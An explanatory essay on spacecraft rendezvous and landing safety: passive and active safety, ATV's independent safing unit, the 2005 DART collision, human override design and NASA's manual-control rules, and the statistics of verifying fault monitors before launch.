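A monitor cannot prevent a collision if the thrusters it commands have failed. Planners therefore choose paths that, for as much of the approach as possible, would miss the target if thrust stopped, a property called passive safety. A planned path can be safe even if the path after a missed burn is not, so *Chance-Constrained, Drift-Safe Guidance for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2024) requires both to satisfy the safety limits.

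Sargent, Mitchell and colleagues (2011), in *A Fault Management Strategy for Autonomous Rendezvous and Capture with the ISS*, describe how engineers applied this to Cygnus, an American cargo ship then in development. Cygnus waits on an orbit 1.4 kilometres below the station's. A lower orbit is faster, and for a small height difference Δ*a* the lower craft moves ahead on each lap by

$$3\pi\,\Delta a \approx 9.4 \times 1.4\ \text{km} \approx 13\ \text{km}$$

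If the burn that should raise it towards the station never happens, Cygnus passes underneath and keeps going. The requirements become less demanding as it gets closer:

| Stage of the approach | What must hold if thrust stops |
|---|---|
| Before the final approach begins | Cygnus stays outside a large safety ellipsoid around the station for at least 24 hours |
| Before people authorise entry into the smaller keep-out sphere | It stays outside that sphere for at least four orbits, about six hours |
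| Inside the sphere | No guarantee of drifting clear; an abort burn must open the distance |

The planners also had to allow for burns that stop early or late, and for the thin air at the station's altitude, which can speed up the drift or reverse it.

Close to the station, the natural drift becomes too weak to rely on. If its thrusters stop, a craft hovering 250 metres below the station accelerates away at about 1 millimetre per second squared. At 10 metres, the acceleration is only 0.04 millimetres per second squared, and a leftover closing speed of a few centimetres per second would carry the craft into the station before the drift could pull it away. *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025) therefore models a rendezvous in two phases, requiring the craft to be passively safe farther out and actively safe nearby. An actively safe craft can still get away on its remaining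 thrusters after a set number have failed. OSIRIS-REx switched from passive to active safety in one step, with the burn 125 metres above Bennu.

### ATV's second pilot

Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), an uncrewed cargo ship of about 20 tonnes, first docked with the International Space Station on 3 April 2008. Nobody could steer it by hand if its automatic systems failed. ESA's *Safety and autonomy make the ATV unique* (2005) explains that the ATV therefore had to stay safe for the station's crew after any two failures.

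Over the last 250 metres, ATV had to stay inside a corridor that ESA describes as "a virtual funnel" and follow a set closing speed. De Pasquale, in *Atv Jules Verne*, gives the corridor's angle as 4 degrees. If that is the angle on either side of the centre line, the funnel's radius was about 17 metres at the start and 1.4 metres at a distance of 20 metres from the port.

Three identical computers flew the ATV and checked one another. This can expose a broken computer, but all three ran the same software, so they could all make the same mistake. ESA therefore added the Monitoring and Safing Unit, a separate pair of computers with different software. ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006) quotes the astronaut Jean-François Clervoy, who compared the unit to "a satellite inside a satellite". It had its own batteries, thrusters and sensors for watching the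 trajectory, and shared only propellant with the main system. Engineers kept its software to 15,000 lines, compared with about half a million in the main computers, so that they could test it thoroughly.

ATV also measured its position in more than one way. It steered with a videometer, which flashed a laser at 26 reflectors on the station and worked out distance and direction from the pattern of light in its images. A second instrument, the telegoniometer, timed laser pulses of a different wavelength. De Pasquale reports that an independent onboard function used the telegoniometer to monitor the corridor and closing speed.

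Both instruments aimed at reflectors on the station, so an error in mounting the reflectors could have affected both. ESA's *State of the art in automatic rendezvous* (2004) therefore slightly overstates the second instrument's independence when it calls it "totally independent". Farther from the station, steering and monitoring both relied on GPS receivers on the two vehicles, although the monitoring function processed the data differently and added accelerometer readings.

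If the Monitoring and Safing Unit detected a critical failure or an unsafe position, it would cut off the main system and fire the thrusters in a collision avoidance manoeuvre. It would turn the solar panels to the Sun and leave the ship in survival mode only after that manoeuvre.

The unit flew this manoeuvre in a test on 14 March 2008, more than 16,000 kilometres behind the station. Clark (2008) reports in *European space freighter checks avoidance feature* that the ship shut down its normal control system and used four attitude thrusters. De Pasquale gives the change of speed as 5.5 metres per second and the thrust as 220 newtons per thruster. Four thrusters would accelerate a 20-tonne ship at about 0.044 metres per second squared, so the burn would have taken around two minutes.

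ATV also took up to 75 seconds to turn and steady itself in the test. At its docking speed of 7 centimetres per second, a ship travels about 5 metres in that time but needs only about 6 centimetres to brake. If a real abort had required the same turn before the burn, this delay would have mattered far more than the strength of the thrusters.

*ATV Jules Verne automated ship docks to the ISS* (2008) reports that the first docking needed no avoidance manoeuvre. The docking was therefore good evidence that the main controller worked, but the evidence for the abort came from the test. In that test, mission controllers chose when to trigger the abort, and no real fault had corrupted the ship's data.

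### The collision of April 2005

Three years before ATV's docking, an American spacecraft hit its target with its collision avoidance system switched on. NASA launched the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART, unrelated to the 2022 asteroid mission with the same initials) on 15 April 2005. The spacecraft was to fly to an old communications satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it for the rest of a 24-hour mission.

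DART could not receive commands because its designers wanted to demonstrate full autonomy, so controllers could not intervene when they saw it using far too much propellant. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the collision to a velocity measurement.

The navigation software compared its estimated position with measurements. When the two differed too much, it discarded the estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver's readings. That receiver's velocity readings were off by about 0.6 metres per second, which if uncorrected amounts to 108 metres in three minutes. Each new estimate therefore drifted away from the measurements until the software reset it again, about every three minutes for the whole mission.

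The cycle could continue because of a setting called the gain, which determines how far each measurement corrects the estimate. In a simplified case, a velocity error pushes the estimate 0.6 metres further off every second, and each measurement then removes a fraction *K* of the accumulated error. The error settles at

$$e = 0.6\,\frac{1-K}{K}\ \text{metres}$$

With *K* at 0.1, the estimate stays about 5 metres off, which a navigation system might tolerate, but with *K* at 0.01 the error approaches 59 metres. The project had lowered the gain shortly before launch, and NASA's investigators found that the original setting would have stopped the cycle.

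The spacecraft carried an optical sensor that could accurately measure the distance to MUBLCOM when it was within 200 metres. The software would turn on this distance measurement only after the craft had passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. The craft's navigation was poor, and it missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. The sensor therefore kept measuring the satellite's direction accurately but never provided its distance.

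This was a dangerous combination, because the spacecraft lined up ever more precisely with MUBLCOM and could not control how far away it was.

The collision avoidance software used the same navigation data as the guidance system. At the moment of contact, the spacecraft was moving towards the satellite at 1.5 metres per second, but its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second.

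At the true speed, the stopping rule calls for braking at 25.5 metres. The false estimate shows no closing speed, so the required distance is zero and the craft appears to have 130 metres to spare, which means the test still passes at the moment of impact. A more cautious threshold would hardly have helped, because the craft would have passed even a test that forbade any approach within 100 metres.

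The real system triggered 83 seconds before contact. The estimate changed with every reset, so it may have been different at that moment than at impact. If the spacecraft was already closing at 1.5 metres per second, it had about 125 metres left. With the assumed braking of 0.05 metres per second squared, it could have reacted and stopped within 32 seconds. The detection came early enough, but the response relied on the same bad data, and according to NASA, errors in the calculated distance and speed prevented the system from acting effectively.

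MUBLCOM survived without significant damage. Less than four minutes after the collision, DART calculated that it was almost out of propellant and began its planned departure, although about 30 per cent remained.

The faults were all ordinary. The team knew about the receiver's velocity error but had not corrected it, because most of them thought the software never used that value. Their simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly, so the tests could not reveal the problem. Under the written requirement, the software had to tolerate an error of 2 metres per second, but the software failed with less than a third of that. Schedule pressure kept the team from properly testing the late change to the gain, and the reviewers did not catch the undersized sphere. The failure analysis had covered what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not what would happen if it kept working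 badly.

### Separate sensing, separate triggers and a safe way out

NASA's investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind carry collision avoidance sensing "completely independent of the spacecraft's primary navigation sensors". Even an inaccurate sensor would be enough, because the monitor could add the sensor's maximum error to the stopping distance. With a rangefinder that could be wrong by 20 metres, the monitor would abort at 45.5 metres. At 1.5 metres per second, this would be about 13 seconds earlier than necessary, but an early abort does much less harm than a collision.

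Independent data can be wrong too, so a monitor needs to check its own inputs. The F-16's system does not start a recovery when a subsystem it depends on has failed, since a bad attitude reading could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. A spacecraft beside a station cannot simply give up its protection this way. On Cygnus, the fault-detection software compares duplicate sensors and rejects faulty ones to keep enough good measurements for an abort at any time.

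A safer remedy for the missed sphere than enlarging it is to switch on a protective measurement as soon as it becomes available, whether or not the craft has completed the previous step. A sphere of 8.3 metres would have been large enough in 2005, but with a slightly worse estimate the craft would have missed that too. Orbital Sciences, which built the 2005 spacecraft, also built Cygnus, whose software starts navigating by lidar once the lidar has acquired the station and its readings have proved consistent. The changeover still depends partly on GPS, which the software uses to set the lidar's first estimate. Designers can also add a deadline, so that a craft with no distance reading by a certain time retreats.

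The retreat needs as much care as the trigger, since a burn that is safe a kilometre away may be dangerous beside the station. Cygnus has two possible retreats. Until it has reached a holding point 250 metres away and received permission to go closer, it would brake against its direction of travel, drop below the station and drift ahead of it. After that, it would fire forwards and away from the station, so that the distance grows at once. *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) presents a more flexible method for craft in lunar orbit, in which the guidance software calculates a new escape if the drift path is no longer safe.

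Fixed burns are easier to check in advance, but they work only from certain starting conditions. Cygnus's monitor therefore checks whether an abort would still succeed, and triggers one before the craft leaves the region where aborts work. To find that region, Sargent and colleagues drew limits around the paths from 1,000 simulated approaches and widened them step by step until aborts from the edge were about to break a safety requirement. A position and a speed that are each within limits can together put the craft on a path back to the station, so the monitor also limits the difference in size between Cygnus's orbit and the station's, which determines how fast Cygnus drifts.

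## When a human override helps and when it cannot

Automatic monitors handle the failures their designers foresaw. People watching an approach may notice others, such as a solar panel bent towards the station, so most missions give them a way to intervene. An override only helps if they have enough time to use it, and they can send it by mistake, like any other command.

### Four kinds of override

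| What people can do | Case for it | Delay it tolerates | New failure it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no uplink | Nobody can send a wrong or malicious command | Any | People can see a fault and be unable to correct it |
| Stop the approach | Engineers can test each response beforehand | Until the escape would no longer work, which may be seconds | A mistaken abort |
| Change settings or the target | People can use what they have learned since launch | Minutes to hours | A command based on stale data |
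| Fly the vehicle by hand | A pilot can respond to something nobody planned for | A fraction of a second | Pilot error, or confusion over who is in control |

The 2005 DART spacecraft could not receive commands, but the ability to send a stop command would have let its controllers end the approach. Stopping is also the easiest override to make safe, because if the spacecraft can retreat from every point on its path, a mistaken stop command wastes only one attempt.

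Letting a crew order aborts can make a good monitor safer, but letting the crew cancel the monitor's aborts can make it much less safe. Suppose a monitor misses 1 per cent of dangerous approaches and wrongly aborts 1 per cent of safe ones, while a watching crew misses 30 per cent and wrongly aborts 3 per cent, and their errors are independent. If either can order an abort, together they miss 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3 per cent, of the dangerous approaches and wrongly abort about 4 per cent of the safe ones. If the crew can cancel the monitor's aborts, so that both have to agree, they miss about 31 per cent of the dangerous approaches, compared with 1 per cent for the monitor alone.

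Telling a spacecraft to change a setting or a target is riskier than telling it to stop, because its position or mode may have changed by the time the command arrives. Suppose controllers see a lander heading for a boulder and tell it to move 10 metres to the right. If its own software has meanwhile moved it 10 metres to the left, the command sends it back towards the boulder. Engineers can reduce this risk by attaching conditions to each command, so that the lander rejects the command if its position or mode no longer matches the data the controllers used.

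Manual control gives people the most freedom, and some spacecraft depend on it. According to ESA, if the automatic approach malfunctions, Soyuz relies on its crew to take over, and the uncrewed Progress cargo ship relies on a crew to steer it by remote control. But pilots can also cause collisions. In June 1997 a cosmonaut aboard the Mir station was steering a Progress by remote control when it struck the station and punctured one of its modules.

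Designers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, by Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, describes an eight-level NASA scale for crewed vehicles. At level 3, the computer acts only after a person approves. At levels 4 and 5, it gives people a limited time to veto the action, and at levels 6 and 7, it acts first and lets them override it afterwards. Level 8 allows no human interaction.

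If the crew doesn't respond, a level 3 system waits and a level 4 system goes ahead. A cargo ship should therefore use level 3 to begin its final approach and level 4 to escape. Overriding an action after it happens helps only if the action can be undone, so it cannot help with a touchdown or an impact.

### Stopping ATV without steering it

At planned holding points, Europe's ATV cargo ship could continue only after controllers in Toulouse sent a "GO" command. During the approach, the station's crew could not steer it but could order it to hold, retreat, escape or abort. The flight director in Toulouse could also interrupt the approach, even if the crew saw nothing wrong.

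The crew's role depended on how far ATV was from the station. When it was more than 20 metres away, the crew's main job was to report a failure to the controllers, who had all the ship's data and enough time to choose a response. Within 20 metres, the crew was to command an escape if the ship left its approach corridor or its safety system malfunctioned.

ATV's escape and abort commands both sent the ship away, but abort went through separate safety computers, so the crew could still use it if the main computers had failed. On ATV's first flight, the astronauts watched the ship through a video camera and had an independent measurement of its distance and closing speed, so an error in its navigation would not necessarily have misled them.

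ESA designed ATV to meet its two-failure safety requirement without human help, and the ship could dock even if the station was empty. The crew's commands were for "failure cases that might have been missed" in the safety analysis. This is a sensible way to treat an override, because if engineers had counted on the astronauts to catch one of the two failures, they could have built a less reliable ship whose safety depended on somebody noticing a problem in time.

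### Is there enough time?

An override is useful only if people can complete the whole response before the harm occurs:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{signal}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{hazard}}$$

*t*<sub>signal</sub> covers both the data coming in and the command going out, and *t*<sub>hazard</sub> is the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the harm. The table applies the test to two invented emergencies, using assumed human times.

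| | Docking watched from the station | Lunar landing watched from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | ATV leaves its corridor 20 m away, closing at 7 cm/s | A lander 40 m up sinks at 2 m/s towards a boulder |
| Detection | 10 s | 3 s |
| Signals | 1 s | 2.6 s |
| Decision | 20 s | 8 s |
| Response | 77 s | 11.5 s |
| Total needed | 108 s | 25 s |
| Time until harm | 286 s | 20 s |

The docking crew has almost three minutes to spare. The response time includes 75 seconds for ATV to turn and steady itself, as it did in its 2008 test, and about 2 seconds to cancel its closing speed. On these figures, a crew that first noticed the problem with ATV less than about 7.5 metres away would be too late. If the thrusters could fire without the turn, the limit would be about 2.3 metres.

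The crew cannot be relied on to stop a fast failure. If a fault left the ship closing at 50 centimetres per second from 20 metres away, it would hit the station in 40 seconds, and the crew would need 30 of those seconds to notice and decide. They could then stop the ship less than 2 metres short of the station, but only if it did not have to turn first. An automatic monitor can react sooner, so it has to handle the fast failures.

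The lunar controllers are about 5 seconds too late. The lander needs 11.5 seconds to move 10 metres sideways and stop, assuming a sideways acceleration of 0.3 metres per second squared. Radio delay is only a tenth of the total time, and the controllers would still be too late if signals were instantaneous. An astronaut on board who spotted the boulder in 1 second and chose a direction in 2 would need 14.5 seconds in all, and would clear it with about 5 seconds to spare.

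Passing the test doesn't mean that people will make the right choice. *Control Authority Network Analysis Applied to Lunar Outpost Deployment* (Alemany, Morse and Easter, 2007) divides a decision into seven steps: sensing, summarising, analysing, deciding, confirming, commanding and executing. Either people or computers can do most of these, on the spacecraft or on Earth. The paper models how the chance of a correct decision grows with the time available. For every combination, that chance levelled off below 100 per cent, however long the decision-makers had.

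The researchers expected computers to do better at routine functions such as navigation, and people with computer help to do better at unexpected ones, such as planning a new way home. The curves use arbitrary units of time and are based on the researchers' best estimates, so they illustrate this expectation but don't test it. Still, having a second person check each abort command involves a real trade-off, because it will prevent some mistakes but also use up seconds that the crew may need.

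### NASA's case for crew control

NASA's human-rating rules set out what a vehicle carrying its astronauts needs before the agency will certify it as acceptably safe for people. The technical standard (NASA, 2023) requires that the crew be able to "manually override higher level software control and automation", including automated aborts and changes of mode or configuration, as long as the "transition to manual control of the system will not cause a catastrophic event".

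*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) gives almost the same rule for vehicles that travel beyond low Earth orbit. Both documents also require that the crew be able to control the vehicle's flight path and attitude manually.

The main argument for these rules is that nobody can fully test complex software. NASA's standard says it is very difficult to prove that such software will never behave dangerously, so it requires a way to limit the damage if it does. It also says that crews improve a system's performance in many situations. A pilot can compare the view from a window with the displays, and may recognise a problem that no programmer wrote a test for.

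However, the standard also allows for human limitations. A vehicle must survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator, even if another system has already failed. During launch, it must start an abort automatically when it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, because people would be too slow. The crew does not need manual control early in the ascent if the margins are so tight that a pilot could only follow the computer's guidance. Under NASA's software handbook, functions needed to keep the crew alive must work without help from the crew or the ground, and designers should consider the possibility that the crew is incapacitated.

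What a manual override can fix depends on where the pilot's commands enter the control system:

| What the pilot can do | Faults the pilot can work around | NASA's view |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among landing points that the guidance software offers | A poor choice of landing point | Not manual control |
| Bypass guidance and command the flight control system | Faulty guidance as well | The minimum |
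| Use an independent flight control system | Faulty flight control as well | The most robust option |

None of these would replace a failed engine. Pilots also need good information to fly well, so the rules call for suitable displays, instruments, video or windows. They also call for a vehicle that is easy to handle.

NASA requires less when an uncrewed craft approaches a crewed one. The crew must at least be able to tell it to hold, continue or break away, which is close to what the station's astronauts could do with ATV. Astronauts on the Moon must also be able to watch an uncrewed lander descending near them and send any commands needed to prevent a catastrophe.

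### The dispute over the Artemis landers

SpaceX and Blue Origin are building landers to take astronauts to the Moon in NASA's Artemis programme. In March 2026 NASA's inspector general, who audits the agency, reported that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the Starship lander meets the manual-control requirement. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) quotes the finding that NASA's tracking of this risk "indicates a worsening trend".

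The auditors worried about what would happen if NASA and SpaceX did not agree on a solution before the critical design review, which clears the way for construction. Either automation might become the only way to land, or SpaceX might have to change the design late. The auditors thought this pressure made SpaceX more likely to ask NASA to waive the requirement.

SpaceX's position is known mostly second-hand. The Daily Perspective's *NASA and SpaceX remain at odds over Starship's manual lunar landing controls* (2026) quotes the audit on the company's "stated acknowledgment and commitment" to meeting the requirement. The AI-generated article also says SpaceX considers its automated landing robust, but quotes nobody from the company. Blue Origin had not yet made its key decisions on manual control, so it had no finished design to defend.

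NASA has compromised with SpaceX on manual control before, for the crewed Dragon capsule. The Silicon Graybeard (2026), a blog relaying an Ars Technica report, says SpaceX wanted only touchscreens with a few flight commands, while NASA wanted something like joysticks. They settled on touchscreens that let astronauts fly the capsule by hand. NASA also gave Dragon a waiver from the manual-control requirement, which suggests that the touchscreens did not fully meet it.

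That waiver is a weak precedent for Starship. A cargo version of Dragon had flown for years before the capsule carried people, whereas Starship will have no comparable record of landing on the Moon. NASA requires one uncrewed demonstration landing first, but that lander does not have to carry all the equipment of the crewed version and will weigh less.

Tribou reports in *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety* that manual control helped the crew of Boeing's Starliner counter failed thrusters on the capsule's first crewed flight, in 2024. NASA later put the incident in its highest mishap category because of what might have happened, although the capsule was back under control before docking. The thrusters had failed, not the guidance software, so a pilot's ability to adapt can matter even when the automation is sound.

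ISS Tracker's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development* notes that the auditors also point to Apollo, whose astronauts used manual control on every lunar landing. Those landings show that trained pilots can land on the Moon, but they give little evidence of how well a modern automatic system would have done. Starship is also much taller than the Apollo lander, at 52 metres compared with 7, and its crew compartment is 35 metres above the ground. A pilot would probably depend on cameras and instruments to judge the last few metres, and if the automation used the same sensors, a bad reading could mislead both.

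Even so, NASA has the better case. An astronaut on board can act in time when a controller on Earth cannot, and Starship's software has controlled so few landings that it could well contain faults nobody has seen. The requirement also allows automation, since the crew need not take over during a normal landing. The schedule should not settle the question, because a waiver would not fix the vehicle's faults.

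NASA agreed to review the Dragon waiver for lessons, as its inspector general had recommended. In May 2026, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* still described the disagreement as open. By October, the agency was waiting for test results before choosing a lander, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). Creech's *NASA's Human Landing System* lists tests with crew in the loop among the development work. These tests could show how well astronauts fly the lander, but a design that only let astronauts pick from the computer's landing points would still break NASA's rule.

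### A mission with no commands

Wall (2026) reports in *Without a single command from the ground* that AstroForge, a company that wants to mine asteroids, is due to launch its Autonomy-1 mission in 2027. After separating from its rocket, the spacecraft is meant to complete the entire mission without a command from Earth.

A company with many distant probes would need fewer operators and less time on large radio antennas if none of the probes needed instructions. How much people could do in an emergency would depend on the design. A spacecraft that needed no instructions could still send back a steady stream of data and carry a receiver that its controllers chose not to use, which would keep an override in reserve. It could also have no receiver at all, as in the arrangement of 2005. Regulators should ask which design they are approving, what the spacecraft would do after a serious fault,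 and whether it could endanger anyone else's spacecraft. The duty of continuing supervision under Article VI would be hard to meet if the spacecraft sent nothing back.

A mission without commands gives up the last-minute override and also the chance for people to fix problems they find during the flight. The hazard map for OSIRIS-REx and the thruster fix for DART, the asteroid-deflection mission, were both fixes of this kind, and people had days or months to work on them. Without commands, a spacecraft would have to notice such problems itself and correct them with rules written before launch.

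## Verifying the boundary before launch

Even a team that can correct its rules during the cruise has few chances to observe them in use, because an impact or a landing happens only once. Most of the evidence that the rules work has to come from tests on the ground.

Engineers call this work verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that those requirements fit the real task. For OSIRIS-REx, a guidance system that hit a 50-metre circle every time would have passed verification but failed validation once the cameras showed that Bennu had no boulder-free circle of that size.

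### From a limit to a test

"Retreat if the navigation becomes unreliable" is a sensible limit, but two testers could disagree about whether a spacecraft had obeyed it. A testable version states the quantity, the threshold, the conditions and the time allowed. For a docking craft, it might read "If two range sensors differ by more than 2 metres in three successive readings taken within 100 metres of the port, begin the retreat within 1 second." Testers can then try differences of 1.9 and 2.1 metres, or two bad readings instead of three.

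Limits on probability are easier to misread. DART's navigators had to deliver the spacecraft to SMART Nav within 15 kilometres of the aim point and 3 seconds of the predicted time, at "67% confidence level (1 sigma)", as Bellerose and colleagues put it. The distance applied on an imaginary plane through Didymos, facing the incoming spacecraft. Along a single line, 67 per cent and one standard deviation mean almost the same thing, but on a plane they do not. If the errors in the two directions are independent and each has a standard deviation *σ* of 15 kilometres, the chance of arriving inside a circle of radius *R* = 15 kilometres is

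$$P = 1 - e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2} = 1 - e^{-1/2} \approx 39\%$$

Reaching 67 per cent would require a standard deviation of about 10 kilometres in each direction. DART's navigators did far better than either figure, but a team that only just met its requirement would need to know which reading the reviewers meant.

Some requirements deserve more testing than others. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Computing System Safety* (2021) tells applicants for commercial launch licenses to identify every computing item that matters to safety and to set requirements for each based on how critical it is. On a docking craft, software that can fire thrusters near the station would rank far above software that compresses pictures.

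Engineers then list the ways the spacecraft could cross each limit. A sensor can stop, freeze on its last value, report late, become noisy, carry a constant error or drift. With five sensors, that makes 30 single faults and 360 pairs of faults on different sensors. The harm each does may depend on when it occurs during the approach.

Constant errors and drifts need to be tested separately. DART's SMART Nav software steered by the change in the target's direction between images, so a constant pointing error cancelled out in the subtraction. Atchison, Bellerose and colleagues (2023) report in *DART Mission Design and Navigation Lessons Learned for Future Planetary Defense Missions* that the software could tolerate a constant bias but not a slowly changing one. A tester who tried only constant errors would have wrongly concluded that the camera's alignment hardly mattered.

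### Running the code and closing the loop

With the requirements and the fault list in hand, a team can work through tests of increasing realism.

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | How the rules behave in thousands of varied cases | Effects missing from its physics |
| Detailed simulation | How subsystems affect one another, for example when a thruster reaches its limit | Effects nobody modelled |
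| Flight processor | Whether the software keeps up and exchanges data correctly | How real sensors and thrusters respond |
| Flight hardware | Whether the devices and their connections work with the software | Weightless motion, or rare failures |
| Injected faults | How the spacecraft responds to the faults on the list | Faults nobody listed |
| Sensors over real terrain | How they cope with real light, shadow and vibration | The ground and light at the destination |
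| Independent review | Mistakes that the designers have stopped noticing | Assumptions that reviewers and designers share |
| Software freeze | That the tested version is the one that flies | Whether that version is any good |

Hobbs and colleagues note in their 2026 framework for testing spacecraft autonomy that traditional processor tests often feed recorded data to the flight computer. This shows that the code runs and how long it takes, but not where the software's decisions lead, because the next recorded reading is the same whatever the software commands. In a closed-loop test, a simulator applies each command to a model of the spacecraft and calculates the next reading from the result.

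Suppose a docking craft is 1 metre to the right of its approach line. Every second, the software commands a sideways shift equal to the offset it measured one second earlier. With recorded data, every command matches its reading and the software passes. In a closed loop, the offsets in metres, second by second, are

$$1,\ 1,\ 0,\ -1,\ -1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1,\ \dots$$

The craft swings from side to side forever because each correction arrives after the previous one has changed the offset. If the software waits for a new measurement after each shift, one correction removes the error.

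Hobbs and colleagues found a related problem while preparing a trained pointing controller that later flew on a small satellite. In closed-loop tests on the flight processor, the controller issued commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. The tests also revealed a mistake in how it calculated those commands.

For their hardware tests, they connected the processor to a twin of the satellite's attitude control board, which drove a set of reaction wheels. A separate computer calculated how the satellite would have turned. They did not measure the force the wheels produced, and they had not yet injected faults such as a failed sensor. The setup therefore tested the connections and normal behaviour much better than the response to faults.

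Hardware tests also run in real time. Running SMART Nav's last four hours once on a test bench would take four hours, so 3,000 runs on one bench would take 500 days. Hobbs and colleagues ran thousands of simple simulations, but only ten processor tests and eight hardware tests.

### What a clean record proves

In a Monte Carlo simulation, engineers run the same operation many times with randomly varied errors and conditions. If the true chance of failure in each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty:

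$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The true rate may be well below the bound, or even zero. The first row shows why eight hardware tests are too few to estimate reliability, even if all eight go perfectly. They are useful for exposing mistakes that occur every time, such as a reversed connection.

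A single failure raises the number of runs a team needs to support 99.9 per cent reliability from 2,995 to about 4,740. If the team fixes the fault, it has to start counting again, because the earlier clean runs tested different software. The team also can't discard the failed run as an anomaly and keep the rest.

Random runs are a poor way to study rare faults. Suppose a range sensor freezes in one approach out of 1,000. In 10,000 random runs it would freeze about ten times, too few to cover the different moments when it might happen. Engineers can instead force the fault in 300 runs, at moments chosen at random. If none of those runs ends in harm, the upper bound on the chance of harm after a freeze is 1 per cent, so a harmful freeze should occur in at most one approach in 100,000. Purely random testing would need about 300,000 clean runs to support the same figure. This estimate holds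 only if the sensor freezes as rarely as the engineers think.

Two other methods look for failures without measuring how common they are. Combinatorial testing covers mixtures of settings. Ten settings with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen runs can include every pair of values. Adaptive stress testing uses the results so far to steer the simulated conditions towards failure. Hobbs and colleagues used both methods on their controller. If 50 out of 1,000 stress-test runs fail, this doesn't mean that 5 per cent of flights would fail, because the search deliberately picks bad conditions.

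### Rules that destroy rockets

American launch safety rules set a numerical requirement for automatic flight termination systems. Such a system compares a rocket's position and speed with rules that people wrote and loaded before launch, such as a line that its predicted impact point must not cross. If the rocket breaks a rule, the system destroys it or shuts down its engines. The system acts on its own because people may not have time to confer when a rocket is heading for a town.

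The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required the designers of a flight termination system to demonstrate a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. Part 450, the newer set of launch rules, keeps that figure for a "highly reliable" flight safety system. According to the Federal Register (2025), an operator that relies on aborting flights to protect the public needs such a system if any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties in uncontrolled areas. At 0.01, a hundred such failures would injure or kill one person on average. If the expected casualties are between 0.001 and 0.01, the operator may use a system that meets a less demanding standard.

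Demonstrating a reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take 2,995 trials without a failure. The 2011 rules instead called for a statistical model of the system and an analysis of single failures that could disable it. Redundancy makes the target easier to reach. If two identical channels each fail 3 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail only 0.09 per cent of the time. A team can support the 3 per cent figure with 99 failure-free tests of a channel. But if the same software error can disable both channels, their failures are not independent and the 0.09 per cent figure no longer holds.

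The requirement also doesn't cover whether people set the boundary in the right place. A termination system could work 999 times in 1,000 and still let a rocket fall on a village missing from the map. A landing or docking team likewise needs separate evidence that the limit is correct and that the system applies it reliably.

### The simulated world

The 3/*n* bound covers only failures that the simulation can produce. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the simulation omits something that would make half of all real attempts fail. That adds 1 percentage point to the risk. After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is only 0.03 per cent, so almost all the remaining risk comes from the possible omission, and a million more runs would not reduce that risk. The team behind the 2005 DART mission had this problem when its simulated GPS receiver measured velocity perfectly.

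A simulation may also leave out what a rule is meant to detect. *Mars Smart Lander Simulations for Entry, Descent, and Landing* (Striepe, Way and colleagues, 2002) describes early work on the project that became NASA's Curiosity rover. The planned lander would scan the ground with a laser and move to a safer spot if necessary. The simulation represented this as a single 100-metre sideways move, always made 300 metres above the ground. No simulated laser had to find a rock, so even a perfect record would have shown only that the lander could make the move. The terrain map had a resolution of one thirty-second of a degree, or about 1.85 kilometres on Mars, far too coarse to include boulders. These simplifications were reasonable seven years before the planned launch, but the results would have been poor evidence at a launch review.

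### SMART Nav's target practice

The SMART Nav team had to simulate an asteroid that nobody had seen up close. Chen and colleagues described these simulations to a Johns Hopkins APL writer before launch. One part modelled gravity, the Sun's position, the motion of the two asteroids and the spacecraft's sensors. A program called the renderer and camera emulator drew the images the camera would take, and the mission's flight software responded to them.

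The engineers based most of their invented shapes on real asteroids, with a potato modelled on Itokawa, a near-sphere on Pallas and a dog bone on Kleopatra. Another shape was a rubber duck. They also varied how much light the surfaces reflected, in case a bright patch caused targeting errors, and changed the properties of the fuel.

The team usually ran about 300 simulations at a time. A full-detail simulation of the last four hours could take up to 12 hours. Peter Ericksen estimated that the team had completed between 10,000 and 20,000 simulations by then. If every run had been free of failures, independent of the others and on the same software, 10,000 runs would support an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the failure rate.

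But the runs did not meet those conditions, because DART often missed in the early ones and the engineers adjusted the software as they went. Only runs made with the final version are evidence of its reliability. One batch of 300 without a miss would support an upper bound of 1 per cent on the chance of a miss. A bound of 0.1 per cent would have required ten such batches, which would have taken about five days if the computers could run 300 at once.

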